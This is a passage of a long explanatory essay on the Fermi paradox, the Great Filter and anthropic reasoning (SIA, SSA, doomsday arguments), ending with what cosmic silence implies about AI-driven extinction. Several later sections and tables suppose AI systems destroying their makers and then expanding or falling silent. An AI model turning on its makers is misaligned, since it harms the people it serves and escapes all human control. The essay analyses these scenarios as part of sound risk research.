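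The short-life answer is less demanding, because it requires a Galaxy that is empty now but has had civilisations before. If civilisations last 200 years and the habitable era lasts 10 billion years, the birth rates that fit span a factor of up to 50 million, or nearly eight orders of magnitude. If we thought the birth rate per planet could lie anywhere within 50 orders of magnitude, the chance that it fits would be about 15%, falling to 4% for a range of 200 orders. Most of the remaining probability would go to birth rates so low that we are the only civilisation the Galaxy has ever had.

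That favours rarity, but it restates Sandberg and colleagues' argument and has the same weakness. The more orders of magnitude we allow below the range, the less likely the short-life answer becomes, and nobody knows how many to allow.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes a second fine-tuning problem, which concerns civilisations that expand and take over everything within reach. For us to exist, such expansions can begin at a rate of no more than about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years. A galaxy of 200 billion stars would then have a two in 100 million chance of producing one over its whole history. If every galaxy had produced ten million civilisations, no more than about one in 500 trillion could have started an expansion. The limit applies to the birth rate of civilisations multiplied by q, the fraction that expand, so either could be small. But a very low birth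 rate would meet the limit without assuming anything about what civilisations do.

### Long-lived but modest

Civilisations might also be common and long-lived without doing anything we could see. Corbet (*A Less Terrifying Universe?*, 2025) thinks this is the least extreme explanation of the silence. He assumes that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above ours and the Galaxy has a moderate number of civilisations at that level. He suggests 100,000, the middle order of magnitude between a single civilisation and ten billion, but admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

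Such civilisations would not surround their stars with solar collectors, because they would be unable to or would have no use for the power. They also would not run a powerful beacon for millions of years. We might hear them only through the signals they leak. If there are 100,000, spread evenly through the Galaxy's disc, the nearest is probably about 260 light years away. There is about a 1% chance of one within 65 light years, the range at which we could detect transmissions like those of NASA's Deep Space Network. It would therefore be unsurprising that we have heard nothing.

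Corbet's explanation has an advantage over most accounts of self-destruction because any limit that physics places on technology applies to every species, whatever its biology or politics. But his evidence that we are near such a limit is thin. He cites slower progress in computer chips, a study that found scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, and the fall in American energy use per person since 1979. A few decades of one species' history are weak evidence of what others could do in a million years.

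His account of probes is even weaker, and he calls it perhaps the weakest link himself. He accepts that sending self-copying probes across the Galaxy may be possible, but thinks civilisations would stop once the benefits no longer outweighed the fear of what the probes might become. He supposes they lose interest after meeting about 100 others much like themselves. With 100,000 civilisations, each would then explore about 0.1% of the Galaxy, which would take less than two million years at a thousandth of the speed of light.

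But if 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1% of the Galaxy, our Solar System would fall within the regions explored by about 100 of them. To avoid this, most civilisations would have to send no probes at all. Corbet suggests that they might pick up one another's leaked signals first and see no need to travel. That could happen, but if each civilisation lasts ten million years, one must arise every century to keep 100,000 in existence. That makes 100 million over the Galaxy's history and, as before, none of them could have let its probes spread without limit.

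We could test Corbet's hypothesis. He cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array might detect a civilisation like ours from about 650 light years away. About ten of his 100,000 civilisations would lie within that distance. More recent calculations by Sheikh and colleagues give much shorter ranges for most of our own signals, so the test may need a larger telescope.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

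We cannot infer how often life begins from its presence on Earth, because any observer will live on a planet where it did. Finding a second, independent origin would be much more informative. Hanson had already considered such a discovery bad news, and Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that Mars would prove lifeless. If life had begun separately on two planets of the same star, it must have begun on millions of planets across the Galaxy, and a late filter would become more likely.

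The more complex the life found beyond Earth, the worse the news, because fewer early steps would remain as candidates for the Great Filter. Fossil microbes would rule out only the earliest steps, while fossils of something like a vertebrate would rule out nearly every step before intelligence. Bostrom wrote that finding such advanced fossils would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

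Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would be bad news for our own prospects, but not decisive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that a second independent example of any step would rule out the possibility that the step is extraordinarily rare. The effect on our prospects depends on how much of the filter we had attributed to that step. In the example with four hypotheses, rarity had a probability of 48% after we accounted for the silence. Suppose we split this equally between life rarely beginning and life rarely becoming intelligent. The microbes would eliminate the first half, and the probability that civilisations are common but short-lived would rise from 26% to 34%.

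The change would be much greater for anyone who accepts the priors of Sandberg and colleagues, because nearly all the uncertainty in those priors is about the origin of life. If life began on almost every suitable planet, their other estimates would give a median of about 3,000 detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. The silence would then be puzzling again, and short lifetimes would be one of the few remaining explanations.

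Life on Mars would suggest that life arises easily only if it began independently of life on Earth. Meteorites have travelled from Mars to Earth, so Martian microbes with our genetic code might be related to us. A lifeless Mars would be only mildly reassuring, because Mars may have been a poor place for life to begin even if life is common on planets more like Earth.

Astronomers have not confirmed life anywhere else, and the telescopes best suited to finding it on Earth-like planets do not exist yet. Corbet points to two proposed missions, the Habitable Worlds Observatory and the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets. For now, the James Webb Space Telescope can study some planets of small red stars, known as red dwarfs. Its first searches for atmospheres on the two innermost planets of one red dwarf, TRAPPIST-1, have not been very promising. That fits a prediction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues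 that red dwarfs' planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than ours. They reason that red dwarfs last so long that, if their planets were as suitable as ours, nearly all intelligent life should arise there, yet we orbit a different kind of star.

Future telescopes could also help show which steps are hard. Mills and colleagues point out that if life rarely begins, gases produced by life should be rare even on planets much like Earth. If life begins easily but seldom evolves the ability to make oxygen, many planets should have air like that of the early Earth, and few should have air like ours. By Bostrom's reasoning, finding many planets with oxygen-rich air produced by life would be worse news than finding microbes on Mars, although we still would not know how often animals go on to build radio telescopes.

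## Does our own existence suggest that self-destruction is common?

Every observer lives on a planet that produced intelligent life, so our own existence does not seem to be evidence of how common civilisations are. Some philosophers argue, however, that we were more likely to exist if the universe produces many civilisations like ours than if it produces hardly any, so our existence is evidence that there are many. If they are right, many species reach our stage but none visibly spreads through space, so nearly all of them must fail at something we have not yet faced.

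The argument relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our situation it implies. Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. With SSA, a hypothesis becomes more probable when observers like us make up a larger share of the reference class, regardless of the total number of observers.

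Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021) uses an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you have to say how the coin landed.

| What you know | Chance of tails under SIA | Chance of tails under SSA |
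|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | 99% | 50% |
| Your room number is between 1 and 10 | 50% | 1% |

The 1% in the last row is a small version of the doomsday argument. If we replace room numbers with the order in which people are born, SSA implies that a future with vastly more people is less likely than we thought, because it would make our early position unusual. SIA also makes that future more likely because it contains more people. The two effects cancel, so the argument fails under SIA.

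### Grace's three worlds

Grace (2010) found in *SIA doomsday* that combining SIA with the Great Filter leads to a different doomsday argument. Her diagram, which Robin Hanson described the same year in *Very Bad News*, shows three possible worlds, each with three planets, and the filter acts at a different point in each. The version below assumes that the filter always stops two planets out of three.

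| World | Where the filter acts | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that expand | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before life | 1 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | Before intelligence | 1 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | Before expansion | 3 | 1 | 33% | 60% |

Five planets across the three worlds reach our stage, and three of them are in world 3. SIA therefore raises the probability of a late filter from a third to 60%. Hanson had guessed that most of the filter was behind us, but he wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity and was far more eager to improve refuges.

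Grace used three planets to keep the diagram simple, but realistic numbers make the shift much larger. Xu quotes an example from Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). Someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter, counted in orders of magnitude, lies ahead of us, and otherwise expects at least one civilisation in ten to get through. Suppose that the whole filter lets one star in 10²¹ through, as Hanson's count of stars suggests. If half of the filter lies ahead, about one star in 30 billion reaches our stage. If one civilisation in ten gets through what remains, only one star in 10²⁰ does. The first hypothesis therefore implies about three billion times as many civilisations like ours, which raises its probability from one in a billion to about 76%.

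SIA defeats the ordinary doomsday argument but creates this one. In *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*, Grace explains that the ordinary argument compares worlds with different numbers of future people but the same number in our position. When the number in our position also varies, SIA favours worlds with more people in our position.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* that the number of civilisations elsewhere should be irrelevant, because we know we live on Earth in particular and they could not have our exact experiences, but later withdrew the objection. If an early filter leaves life on only one planet in four, Earth had a one in four chance of being inhabited, whereas if a later filter leaves life on all four, Earth was certain to be. Our existence is therefore still evidence for the later filter, even though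 no other planet could have produced us.

### Dividing by q

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, replaced the three worlds with a model of the whole universe. They asked how SIA should change our estimate of q, the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand.

1. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage in each region of empty space. Olson and Ord gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude of γ, which makes its probability density proportional to 1/γ.
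2. The fraction q of these civilisations expand in all directions at the same speed, v. The share of the universe that is still empty today is e^(−γ × q × K), where K is proportional to v³ and also depends on the history of planet formation.
3. Civilisations like ours can arise only where space is still empty, so their number today is proportional to γ × e^(−γ × q × K).
4. SIA multiplies the prior by this number. The 1/γ in the prior cancels the γ, leaving e^(−γ × q × K).
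5. Adding this up over all values of γ gives 1 / (q × K).

We should therefore divide our prior for q by q, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If expansion is rare, civilisations can be common and still leave room in the universe for newcomers like us. When q is 100 times smaller, γ can be 100 times larger.

Suppose we start with equal odds on q being 0.1 or 0.001. Dividing 0.5 by each value gives 5 and 500, so the probabilities become about 1% and 99%.

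Nearly all of this shift comes from SIA. If we instead treat the emptiness of our part of space as ordinary evidence, without favouring hypotheses that imply more observers, the probability of the lower value rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. This assumes that γ could lie anywhere within the 110 orders of magnitude that Olson and Ord mention, and that expansions move at half the speed of light. The rise is so small because most of the possible birth rates are so low that the universe would be empty whatever q was.

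### When the shift is smaller

The division by q requires a very wide prior for the birth rate, γ. If q could be as low as one in 10,000 and v as low as a tenth of the speed of light, the prior has to cover values of γ from well below 0.001 to well above 10,000 births per cubic billion light years per billion years. If we had good independent evidence that civilisations hardly ever arise, the universe would be almost empty for any q, and SIA would not change our estimate. The shift also disappears if we are certain from the start that expansion is too slow or too rare to matter.

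The conclusion depends heavily on the lowest value of q we consider. If we give equal weight to every order of magnitude, SIA puts most of the probability near the bottom of the range we choose. With a range from one in 10,000 up to 1, 90% of the probability falls below one in 1,000. If we extend the range down to one in a trillion, 90% falls below one in 100 billion.

Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, obtained the same division by q from a more detailed simulation, but did not allow q to be below 1%. In one set of runs, the best-fitting world had a q of about 2.5%, with about 7,000 expansions beginning in a volume the size of the observable universe. That implies about 280,000 civilisations at our stage, or one for every 360,000 galaxies like ours. Almost all of them would fail to expand, but our Galaxy would probably never have had another civilisation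 at our stage.

If every galaxy had produced ten million civilisations, q would have to be far lower, at most about one in 500 trillion. SIA can make such a value probable, but only if we gave it some probability to begin with.

### Slow ships as a test

The same derivation divides the prior for v by v³. If we thought the top practical speed was equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light, under SIA we would be 99.9% sure of the lower one, because slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Olson and Ord therefore predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send very small probes to nearby stars at a fifth of the speed of light, will meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds come to look practical, they say, something must be wrong with SIA or with their model of the universe, and we should also stop believing the raised estimate of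 risk.

Astronomers have already looked at the sky and seen no expansions, which counts against low speeds and weakens this test. By Olson and Ord's formula, a survey that finds no expansions but would have caught half of the visible ones reduces the 99.9% to 63%. A survey that would have caught only a tenth reduces it to 88%, and a perfect survey would return it to 50%. Olson and Ord do not estimate how many expansions existing observations would have revealed.

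A survey that finds no expanding civilisations doesn't change the estimate of q, the chance that a civilisation expands. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a lower q implies a proportionally higher estimate of the rate at which civilisations arise, so the expected number of expansions in our sky stays the same.

### Failing to expand

Although extinction is only one way of failing to expand, Olson and Ord conclude that SIA must raise our estimate of extinction risk. They split q into independent factors, such as the chance of surviving until the technology exists and the chance of expanding after that. If every civilisation faces the same challenges, the same derivation divides the prior for each factor by that factor. For example, if we thought the chance of survival was equally likely to be 90% or 10%, SIA would make the lower value nine times as likely as the higher, and our average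 estimate of survival would drop from 50% to 18%.

That result holds only if we rule out the possibility that expansion is practically impossible. Suppose we give impossibility a 1% chance, and the highest birth rate we consider is a million times the rate at which expanding civilisations would begin to fill the universe if expansion were possible. If nobody can travel, space would stay empty even at that highest rate, so SIA makes us more than 99.9% sure that expansion is impossible. The number of civilisations like ours then no longer depends on how many survive, so our estimate of survival returns almost exactly to 50% and SIA no longer predicts doom. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, likewise notes that even a modest prior chance that colonisation is impossible could dominate the answer.

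If humanity did start to expand, the shift in q would reverse completely. We would weight each value of q by the chance of success it had given us, which is q itself, and this would cancel the earlier division by q. In the example with q at 0.1 or 0.001, the odds would return to 50:50. Olson and Ord point out that the revised estimate would then be informative only about other civilisations, because we would already have passed the dangers it concerns.

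### An AI that expands counts as a success

SIA gives no extra support to the hypothesis that AI often destroys its makers and then spreads through space, because q includes expansion by anyone or anything. The four hypotheses below start with equal probability.

| Hypothesis | Makers survive and expand | AI destroys its makers and expands | AI destroys its makers, then stops | Makers survive but stay at home | q | Probability after SIA |
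|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 45.5% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 | 45.5% |

AI destroys nine times as many species under A as under B, but SIA favours neither because q is the same in both. SIA favours C over A by ten to one, although AI destroys species just as often under both. It does not distinguish C from D, although AI destroys no species under D.

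A reader's comment on Grace's summary of her thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, concludes that SIA makes AI less of a concern relative to other threats to our survival. That follows if an AI that defeats its makers would usually expand, which Finnveden also considers likely. But the claim is only about relative concern. Hypothesis A would still be disastrous for the makers, and SIA makes it less probable only because such a universe has fewer civilisations at our stage.

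### Does the date matter?

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, but later objected in *SIA won't doom you* (Armstrong 2010) that an empty sky is stronger evidence of a filter in an older galaxy. If a civilisation arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed, an empty sky would be no evidence of a filter, because the civilisation would probably be the first. If it arose after a trillion years, an empty sky would be overwhelming evidence. We know roughly how old our Galaxy is, so Armstrong argued that SIA should count only civilisations at our stage at about the present time. We can then use SIA to infer that there are many of them now, but not to infer anything directly about their future.

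He gave the example of a universe in which life always takes several billion years to start but nothing then stops it. Its galaxies would now be full of civilisations at our stage, all about to expand. SIA also favours this universe, even though it has no filter.

Grace replied that her argument depends only on the past and the present. If there are many civilisations now, there were probably many earlier, and none of those expanded. So until now the filter has come after our stage, and it is unlikely to have just moved. This seems a good reply, because Armstrong's universe requires civilisations to appear almost simultaneously, even though the median Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than ours. SIA does not favour that coincidence over a late filter that allows equally many civilisations today. Olson and Ord's model also includes our date of arrival, but the date cancels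 out when they rescale the probabilities.

Armstrong's other objection concerned priors. He imagined two worlds with early filters and two with late ones. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. With equal priors, SIA favours the more populous world in each pair, but the chance of a late filter stays at one half. With suitably chosen priors, the chance of an early filter even rises, from 10% to about 12%.

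Grace answered that SIA always favours the later filter if we compare worlds of the same size. Making the worlds with early filters larger can cancel the effect, but we have no obvious reason to think that a universe where life rarely begins would contain more planets. Armstrong thought SIA would probably still raise the chance of doom, though only slightly.

### Simulated people and infinite worlds

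SIA favours whatever produces the most observers in our situation, and that may not be a late filter. Xu, who based his essay on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, points out that a civilisation spread across galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier history. The simulated people would have experiences like ours, and they could vastly outnumber everyone on planets like Earth. If a universe with expansion contained a trillion times as many observers like us as one with a late filter, SIA would favour expansion by a trillion to one, other things being equal.

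Even if there were only a one in a million chance that simulated people could be conscious, the simulation hypothesis would still be favoured by a million to one. Xu, who does not endorse SIA himself, concludes that someone who accepts it should believe that we are in a simulation run by an expanded civilisation, and should have no strong view about late filters in the universe outside the simulation.

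In the discussion of Cook's model, one commenter replied that SIA still implies doom for us, because a simulation of our period probably will not last long. If we assume that we are not simulated, the original argument also applies in full again, because only unsimulated civilisations then count. Cook agreed with both points. But switching off a simulation is not evidence that real civilisations destroy themselves, so the first point does not restore the short-life answer. We could restore it only by assuming that we are not simulated, which means setting aside the hypothesis that SIA favours most.

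Many philosophers would take the simulation result as a reason to reject SIA. Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher is also meant to count against it. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Anyone who accepts SIA has to agree with the philosopher. Milan Ćirković reviewed the arguments for SIA in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* and found them flawed or inconclusive.

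The problem is worse if the universe might be infinite. Shulman and Bostrom observe in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that if we give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that Grace's conclusion then no longer follows. An infinite universe has infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether they arise around every star or once in a trillion galaxies, so SIA no longer favours the hypothesis that they are common. Olson and Ord instead count observers per unit of volume, and Cook uses a very large but finite region. Both methods make the calculations work again, but they add an assumption that isn't part of SIA.

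### What the self-sampling assumption implies

Under SSA, the result depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, everyone in it is in our position in all three of Grace's worlds, so each world keeps its probability of one third. If the class also includes civilisations that have expanded, and each of these has a million times as many people as ours, observers like us make up about three times as large a share of the class in world 3 as in either of the others. The probability of world 3 then rises to 60%, the same as under SIA.

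In her summary, Grace points out that extending the reference class back to creatures at earlier stages favours smaller filters in our past, because a severe early filter would make observers at our stage a smaller fraction of the class. She concludes that SIA, SSA and a third approach, full non-indexical conditioning, all broadly imply that we have underestimated the filters ahead. The third approach is based on how likely a world is to contain anybody with exactly our experiences. In the abstract of her thesis, Grace is more guarded and says that SSA gives different results with some parameters.

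The choice between the two assumptions makes a much bigger difference to the probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Using priors similar to those of Sandberg and colleagues, Cook calculated that this probability was 0.2% or less under SIA. Under SSA it ranged from 64% to 95%, depending on the priors, the reference class and whether expanded civilisations run simulations.

An example from Finnveden shows where the difference comes from. Suppose civilisations arise around either one star in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so it would contain around 100 civilisations in the first case and almost certainly none in the second. If the whole universe is finite but large enough for us to exist somewhere in either case, SSA gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis. SIA favours the more crowded universe by ten billion to one.

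### What remains without SIA

Even someone who rejects SIA should accept that the birth rate multiplied by q is small, because the silence alone implies it. SIA adds the claim that civilisations often reach our stage. Without SIA, we have to judge how often they do from biology and astronomy.

Direct evidence that intelligence evolves easily, such as the remains of several independent civilisations, could therefore replace SIA. We would then lower our estimate of q by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, without any assumption about observers, though we would still need to find out what had stopped those civilisations.

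Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids assigning probabilities to our place among observers. Instead, we decide how to act given that everyone in exactly our situation will make the same choice. For someone who wants the greatest total good, a choice matters more if more civilisations are making it, so crowded universes get extra weight in decisions. Xu and Shulman prefer this theory to SIA, and Finnveden adopts it.

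But Finnveden notes that if no civilisation can leave its own solar system, each has much less influence over the future. The two effects roughly cancel, since many civilisations with small futures can affect about as much of the universe as a few with large ones. Such a person should therefore compare a universe with many confined civilisations and one with a few expanding ones by how likely each seemed before any argument from our existence.

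## What does the silence say about how often AI ends a civilisation?

The base rate of AI-driven extinction is the share of civilisations with advanced AI that the AI destroys. "Advanced" here means capable of destroying its makers. If 1,000 civilisations arise, 900 destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases before they have advanced AI, and AI destroys 50 of the other 100, the base rate is 50%. AI has destroyed only 5% of all the civilisations that arose. A species about to build advanced AI would want to know the 50%, because the 5% is low mainly due to how few civilisations lived long enough to build it.

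A civilisation that reaches advanced AI can end up in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Counts towards the base rate? | Would we expect to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet takeover | AI destroys its makers, then stops working or stays quiet | Yes | No |
| Visible takeover | AI destroys its makers and expands visibly | Yes | Yes |
| Other destruction | Something other than AI destroys the civilisation | No | No |
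| Quiet survival | The makers survive without doing anything we could see | No | No |
| Visible survival | The makers survive and expand visibly | No | Yes |

Some cases are hard to classify. If AI systems turned a crisis into a nuclear war, as in one of Garrett's scenarios, it seems fair to blame AI only if there would have been no war without it.

The silence is evidence against visible takeovers and visible survival, but it doesn't limit how common the other three outcomes are. Quiet takeovers could make up anything from none to all of those cases, so AI could end anywhere from 0 to 100% of civilisations.

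### How tight is the limit?

Suppose that M civilisations have reached advanced AI, independently of one another and early enough for us to see any visible result. If v is the combined share of visible takeovers and visible survival, the chance that none of the M became visible is

(1 − v)^M

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, use an expression of the same form. They count each of the perhaps 10²² potentially habitable planets in the observable universe as a trial that can fail at any step from the origin of life onwards.

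When M is large, this chance is about e^(−M × v), which falls to 5% when M × v is 3. So if no civilisation has become visible, we can be 95% confident that v is below about 3 / M. The table gives exact limits for small M.

| Civilisations that reached advanced AI (M) | Upper limit on the visible share (v) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million |

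The last row applies if one civilisation has arisen every 1,000 years for 10 billion years and all of them reached advanced AI. If only one in 100 did, M is 100,000 and the limit is a hundred times looser. We can infer almost nothing from the silence if only one civilisation reached advanced AI, and nothing if humans are the first.

Whether civilisations' outcomes are independent also matters. If the first civilisation to spread did so quietly and stopped all later ones from becoming visible, the silence would be evidence about one civilisation's choice rather than ten million separate outcomes. Nobody here could have observed an expansion that took over the Earth before humans evolved, so how much we learn from not seeing one depends on the same disputes about observers as the self-indication assumption. This problem does not arise for expansions that would have left the Earth alone or that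 began in distant galaxies.

To put a limit on the base rate itself, we have to assume something about how AI behaves after a takeover. Let x be the fraction of takeovers that become visible. The base rate multiplied by x cannot exceed v, so the base rate is below about 3 / (M × x). If M is ten million and x is one half, AI can have taken over fewer than one civilisation in a million. If only one takeover in a million becomes visible, the limit rises to 30%, and if even fewer do, it soon passes 100% and no longer constrains the base rate.

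This quantifies the expansion objection, but the same calculation applies to survivors. If half of the civilisations that survive advanced AI expand visibly, fewer than one in a million can have survived it. Someone who accepts both the objection and this assumption about survivors, and also thinks that M is ten million, must believe that something other than AI destroyed nearly every civilisation after it had built advanced AI. That is much harder to believe than that M is small.

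### Three Galaxies that look alike

The three imaginary Galaxies below would all probably look empty to us. In the first two, one civilisation arises every 1,000 years and is detectable for 200.

| Galaxy | Civilisations before us | Reached advanced AI | Destroyed by AI | Base rate | Chance that we see nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills silently | 10 million | 10 million | 9,999,000 | 99.99% | 82% |
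| Other causes kill first | 10 million | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 82% |
| Almost none arise | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 100% |

In the first Galaxy, advanced AI destroys nearly every species that builds it, and then the AI itself breaks down. The 1,000 species that survive live quietly. In the second, nuclear war and engineered diseases always strike before any species builds advanced AI. The third has never had a civilisation other than ours. In the second and third, the rate at which advanced AI destroys the civilisations that build it is undefined, because none has built it.

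If every species in the first Galaxy instead survived advanced AI but stopped giving off signals after 200 years, the sky would look the same, even though the base rate of AI ending a civilisation would be zero.

AI could still be dangerous even if the base rate is undefined. If civilisations in the second Galaxy did build advanced AI, it might destroy 99% of them, but there would be no past cases to learn from, however well our telescopes worked.

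### Would other species' fates apply to us?

If we learned that AI had destroyed 90% of the species that built it, our own risk would be 90% only if we had no way to tell ourselves apart from them. If a tenth of those species were unusually cautious and AI destroyed only 10% of that group, it must have destroyed about 99% of the rest. Our risk could be 10% or 99%, and we would have to study ourselves to find out which group we belong to.

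Other species might not have rival companies or states racing to build AI first, or might find it much easier to agree to stop. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), a physician's account of a lecture by James Miller, makes this point by noting that we don't expect aliens to have our heart rhythms or liver enzymes. Our civilisation is a product of human brains, so there is even less reason to expect theirs to resemble it.

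The technology might vary much less than the species that build it. Computers obey the same physics everywhere, and a capable machine with the wrong goal could endanger any species that built it. Garrett expects every technological civilisation to develop AI that improves itself, and to misjudge its effects badly. His only example is humanity, but the first is plausible for any species that builds computers and keeps improving them. Other species' experience would apply to us fairly well if the danger comes mainly from how hard such machines are to control, but it might hardly apply if the danger comes mainly from competition to build them first and poor cooperation.

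In the first of the three Galaxies, the differences between species hardly matter. Millions of species with different biology and politics have built AI, and only one in 10,000 has survived. If we knew we lived in that Galaxy, we would have little reason to expect to do better, but we cannot tell from the silence whether we do.

### If many others would have tried the same thing

Miller compares humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried before has died. Such a climber might sensibly avoid the obvious route.

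Carl Shulman had made a stronger version of this argument in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), illustrating it with a story from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night and finds Death waiting there, because Death had always expected to meet him in Aleppo. Shulman applies this to a late filter that stops almost every civilisation from colonising the stars. If such a filter exists, civilisations like ours can almost never have adopted a strategy that works. If we adopt one, that is strong evidence that it will fail, unless we are very unusual in adopting it. Knowing about the Great Filter is not unusual enough, since many other civilisations would have thought of it too.

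The 3 / M limit shows how unusual our strategy would have to be to have a good chance of producing a visible expansion. If ten million civilisations have reached our stage and one in 100 adopted a particular strategy, it has had 100,000 trials. None led to a visible expansion, so its chance of producing one is probably below 3 in 100,000. If only one civilisation in a million adopted it, there have been ten trials, and the chance could be as high as 26%. If none adopted it, the chance could be as high as 100%.

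Shulman's reasoning seems right if the filter is late, but it concerns strategies that both avoid disaster and allow colonisation. The silence would be just as consistent with a strategy that saved every species that adopted it but left them all living quietly at home. We therefore can't infer from the silence that common precautions against AI fail to prevent extinction.

The argument also depends on other civilisations having existed. Miller's climber knows that people have tried the mountain, but we see no trace of other civilisations, living or dead, and we would see the same if there had never been any.

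In a further reply, *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether the world's leaders take the Great Filter seriously, or are ever likely to. If they probably never will, civilisations whose leaders do take it seriously may be rare, and we need not assume that every earlier civilisation tried the same precautions. It would be best for us if our leaders took it seriously and we had evidence that persuading them had been very hard. Succeeding in this would itself suggest that it was not so hard, but Armstrong thinks we can still judge the difficulty from what we observe.

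### Using the silence to set policy

In *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, Miller and Felton (2017) argue that the silence should make us less confident in "low hanging fruit", meaning cheap strategies with few side effects and a good chance of success, because these are the ones that earlier civilisations are most likely to have tried. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote the relevant passages in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*.

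They also suggest using knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. For example, if nobody could have detected dark energy a billion years ago because the universe had not expanded enough, we should try especially hard to work out whether it could help us survive. Few discoveries are likely to qualify, and it is hard to see how knowing about dark energy would help. Their proposal that astronomers look for planets destroyed by physics experiments is more practical, because finding one would identify a specific danger.

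More surprisingly, they think the silence should make us slightly more willing to build a self-improving superintelligence, because one that went wrong might expand and destroy everything in its path. We see no such expansions, so perhaps few civilisations have tried this strategy, and it may still work.

A superintelligence that served its makers well might also expand, so the silence limits how common visible takeovers and visible survival can be together. We can't infer from it how often one happens compared with the other, which anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence needs to know. An untried strategy may have escaped Shulman's argument and still be very bad.

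Turchin and Yampolskiy consider choosing a strategy at random. If every civilisation picks the strategy that looks best and all of them die, a random choice might avoid their shared mistake. For instance, we might randomly pick one of nanotechnology, synthetic biology and high-energy physics, and give it up. They leave AI off that list because it might solve the other problems, and because it could expand, which makes it unlikely to be the filter.

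They accept that the chance of success would be small. If 100 civilisations had died and random choices saved one in ten, we would expect to see about ten survivors. For 100 dead civilisations they suggest making about seven random yes-or-no choices, which would give us at best about a 1% chance of success. They also point out that if every civilisation chose at random, the resulting bad choices might be what killed them.

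Choosing a plan at random makes sense only for someone almost certain that a late filter exists. Suppose an ordinary, sensible plan has a 90% chance of success if the filter is early and none if it is late, while a random plan has a 50% chance if the filter is early and a 1% chance if it is late. If the probability of a late filter is 26%, the ordinary plan succeeds 67% of the time and the random one 37%. The random plan is more likely to succeed only when the probability of a late filter exceeds about 97.6%. Turchin and Yampolskiy describe choosing at random as a last resort.

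These figures are invented, but the ordinary plan does better for a general reason. If the filter is late and nearly inescapable, no plan helps much, so we should choose between plans mostly by how well they do in cases where the choice matters. The same reasoning answers the opposite worry, that a late filter would make precautions pointless.

Verendel and Häggström conclude more modestly that if q, the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand, is very small, our situation may require even more care than we had realised. But we cannot infer from a small q what to be careful about, and q could be small because most civilisations survive without expanding.

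Their calculations also show how much estimates of q depend on the assumptions behind them. Discovering primitive life on another planet would lower the estimate if the chances of life, of a civilisation and of expansion are treated as independent, but raise it if all three are assumed to be equal. The second assumption describes a universe that is either friendly to complexity at every stage or hostile at every stage. Even under that assumption, the silence of 10²² planets would imply that each chance is below about one in 15 million, so the discovery could not be very good news. They consider the assumption of equal chances too extreme, but conclude that all results of this kind are "highly tentative".

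Armstrong's advice on which risks to study is more useful. Suppose the estimated risk that nuclear war will destroy civilisation is 10%. One new paper finds that earlier work missed many important facts and lowers the estimate to 5%. Another uses excellent data and raises it to 20%. The second paper makes nuclear war a worse candidate for the Great Filter, even though it raises the estimated risk. A filter needs a probability of something like 99.99%, which is unlikely if the 20% estimate is well supported, whereas the poorly supported 5% could still be badly wrong. Someone worried about a late filter should therefore pay more attention to poorly understood dangers, such as biotechnology, than to asteroids.

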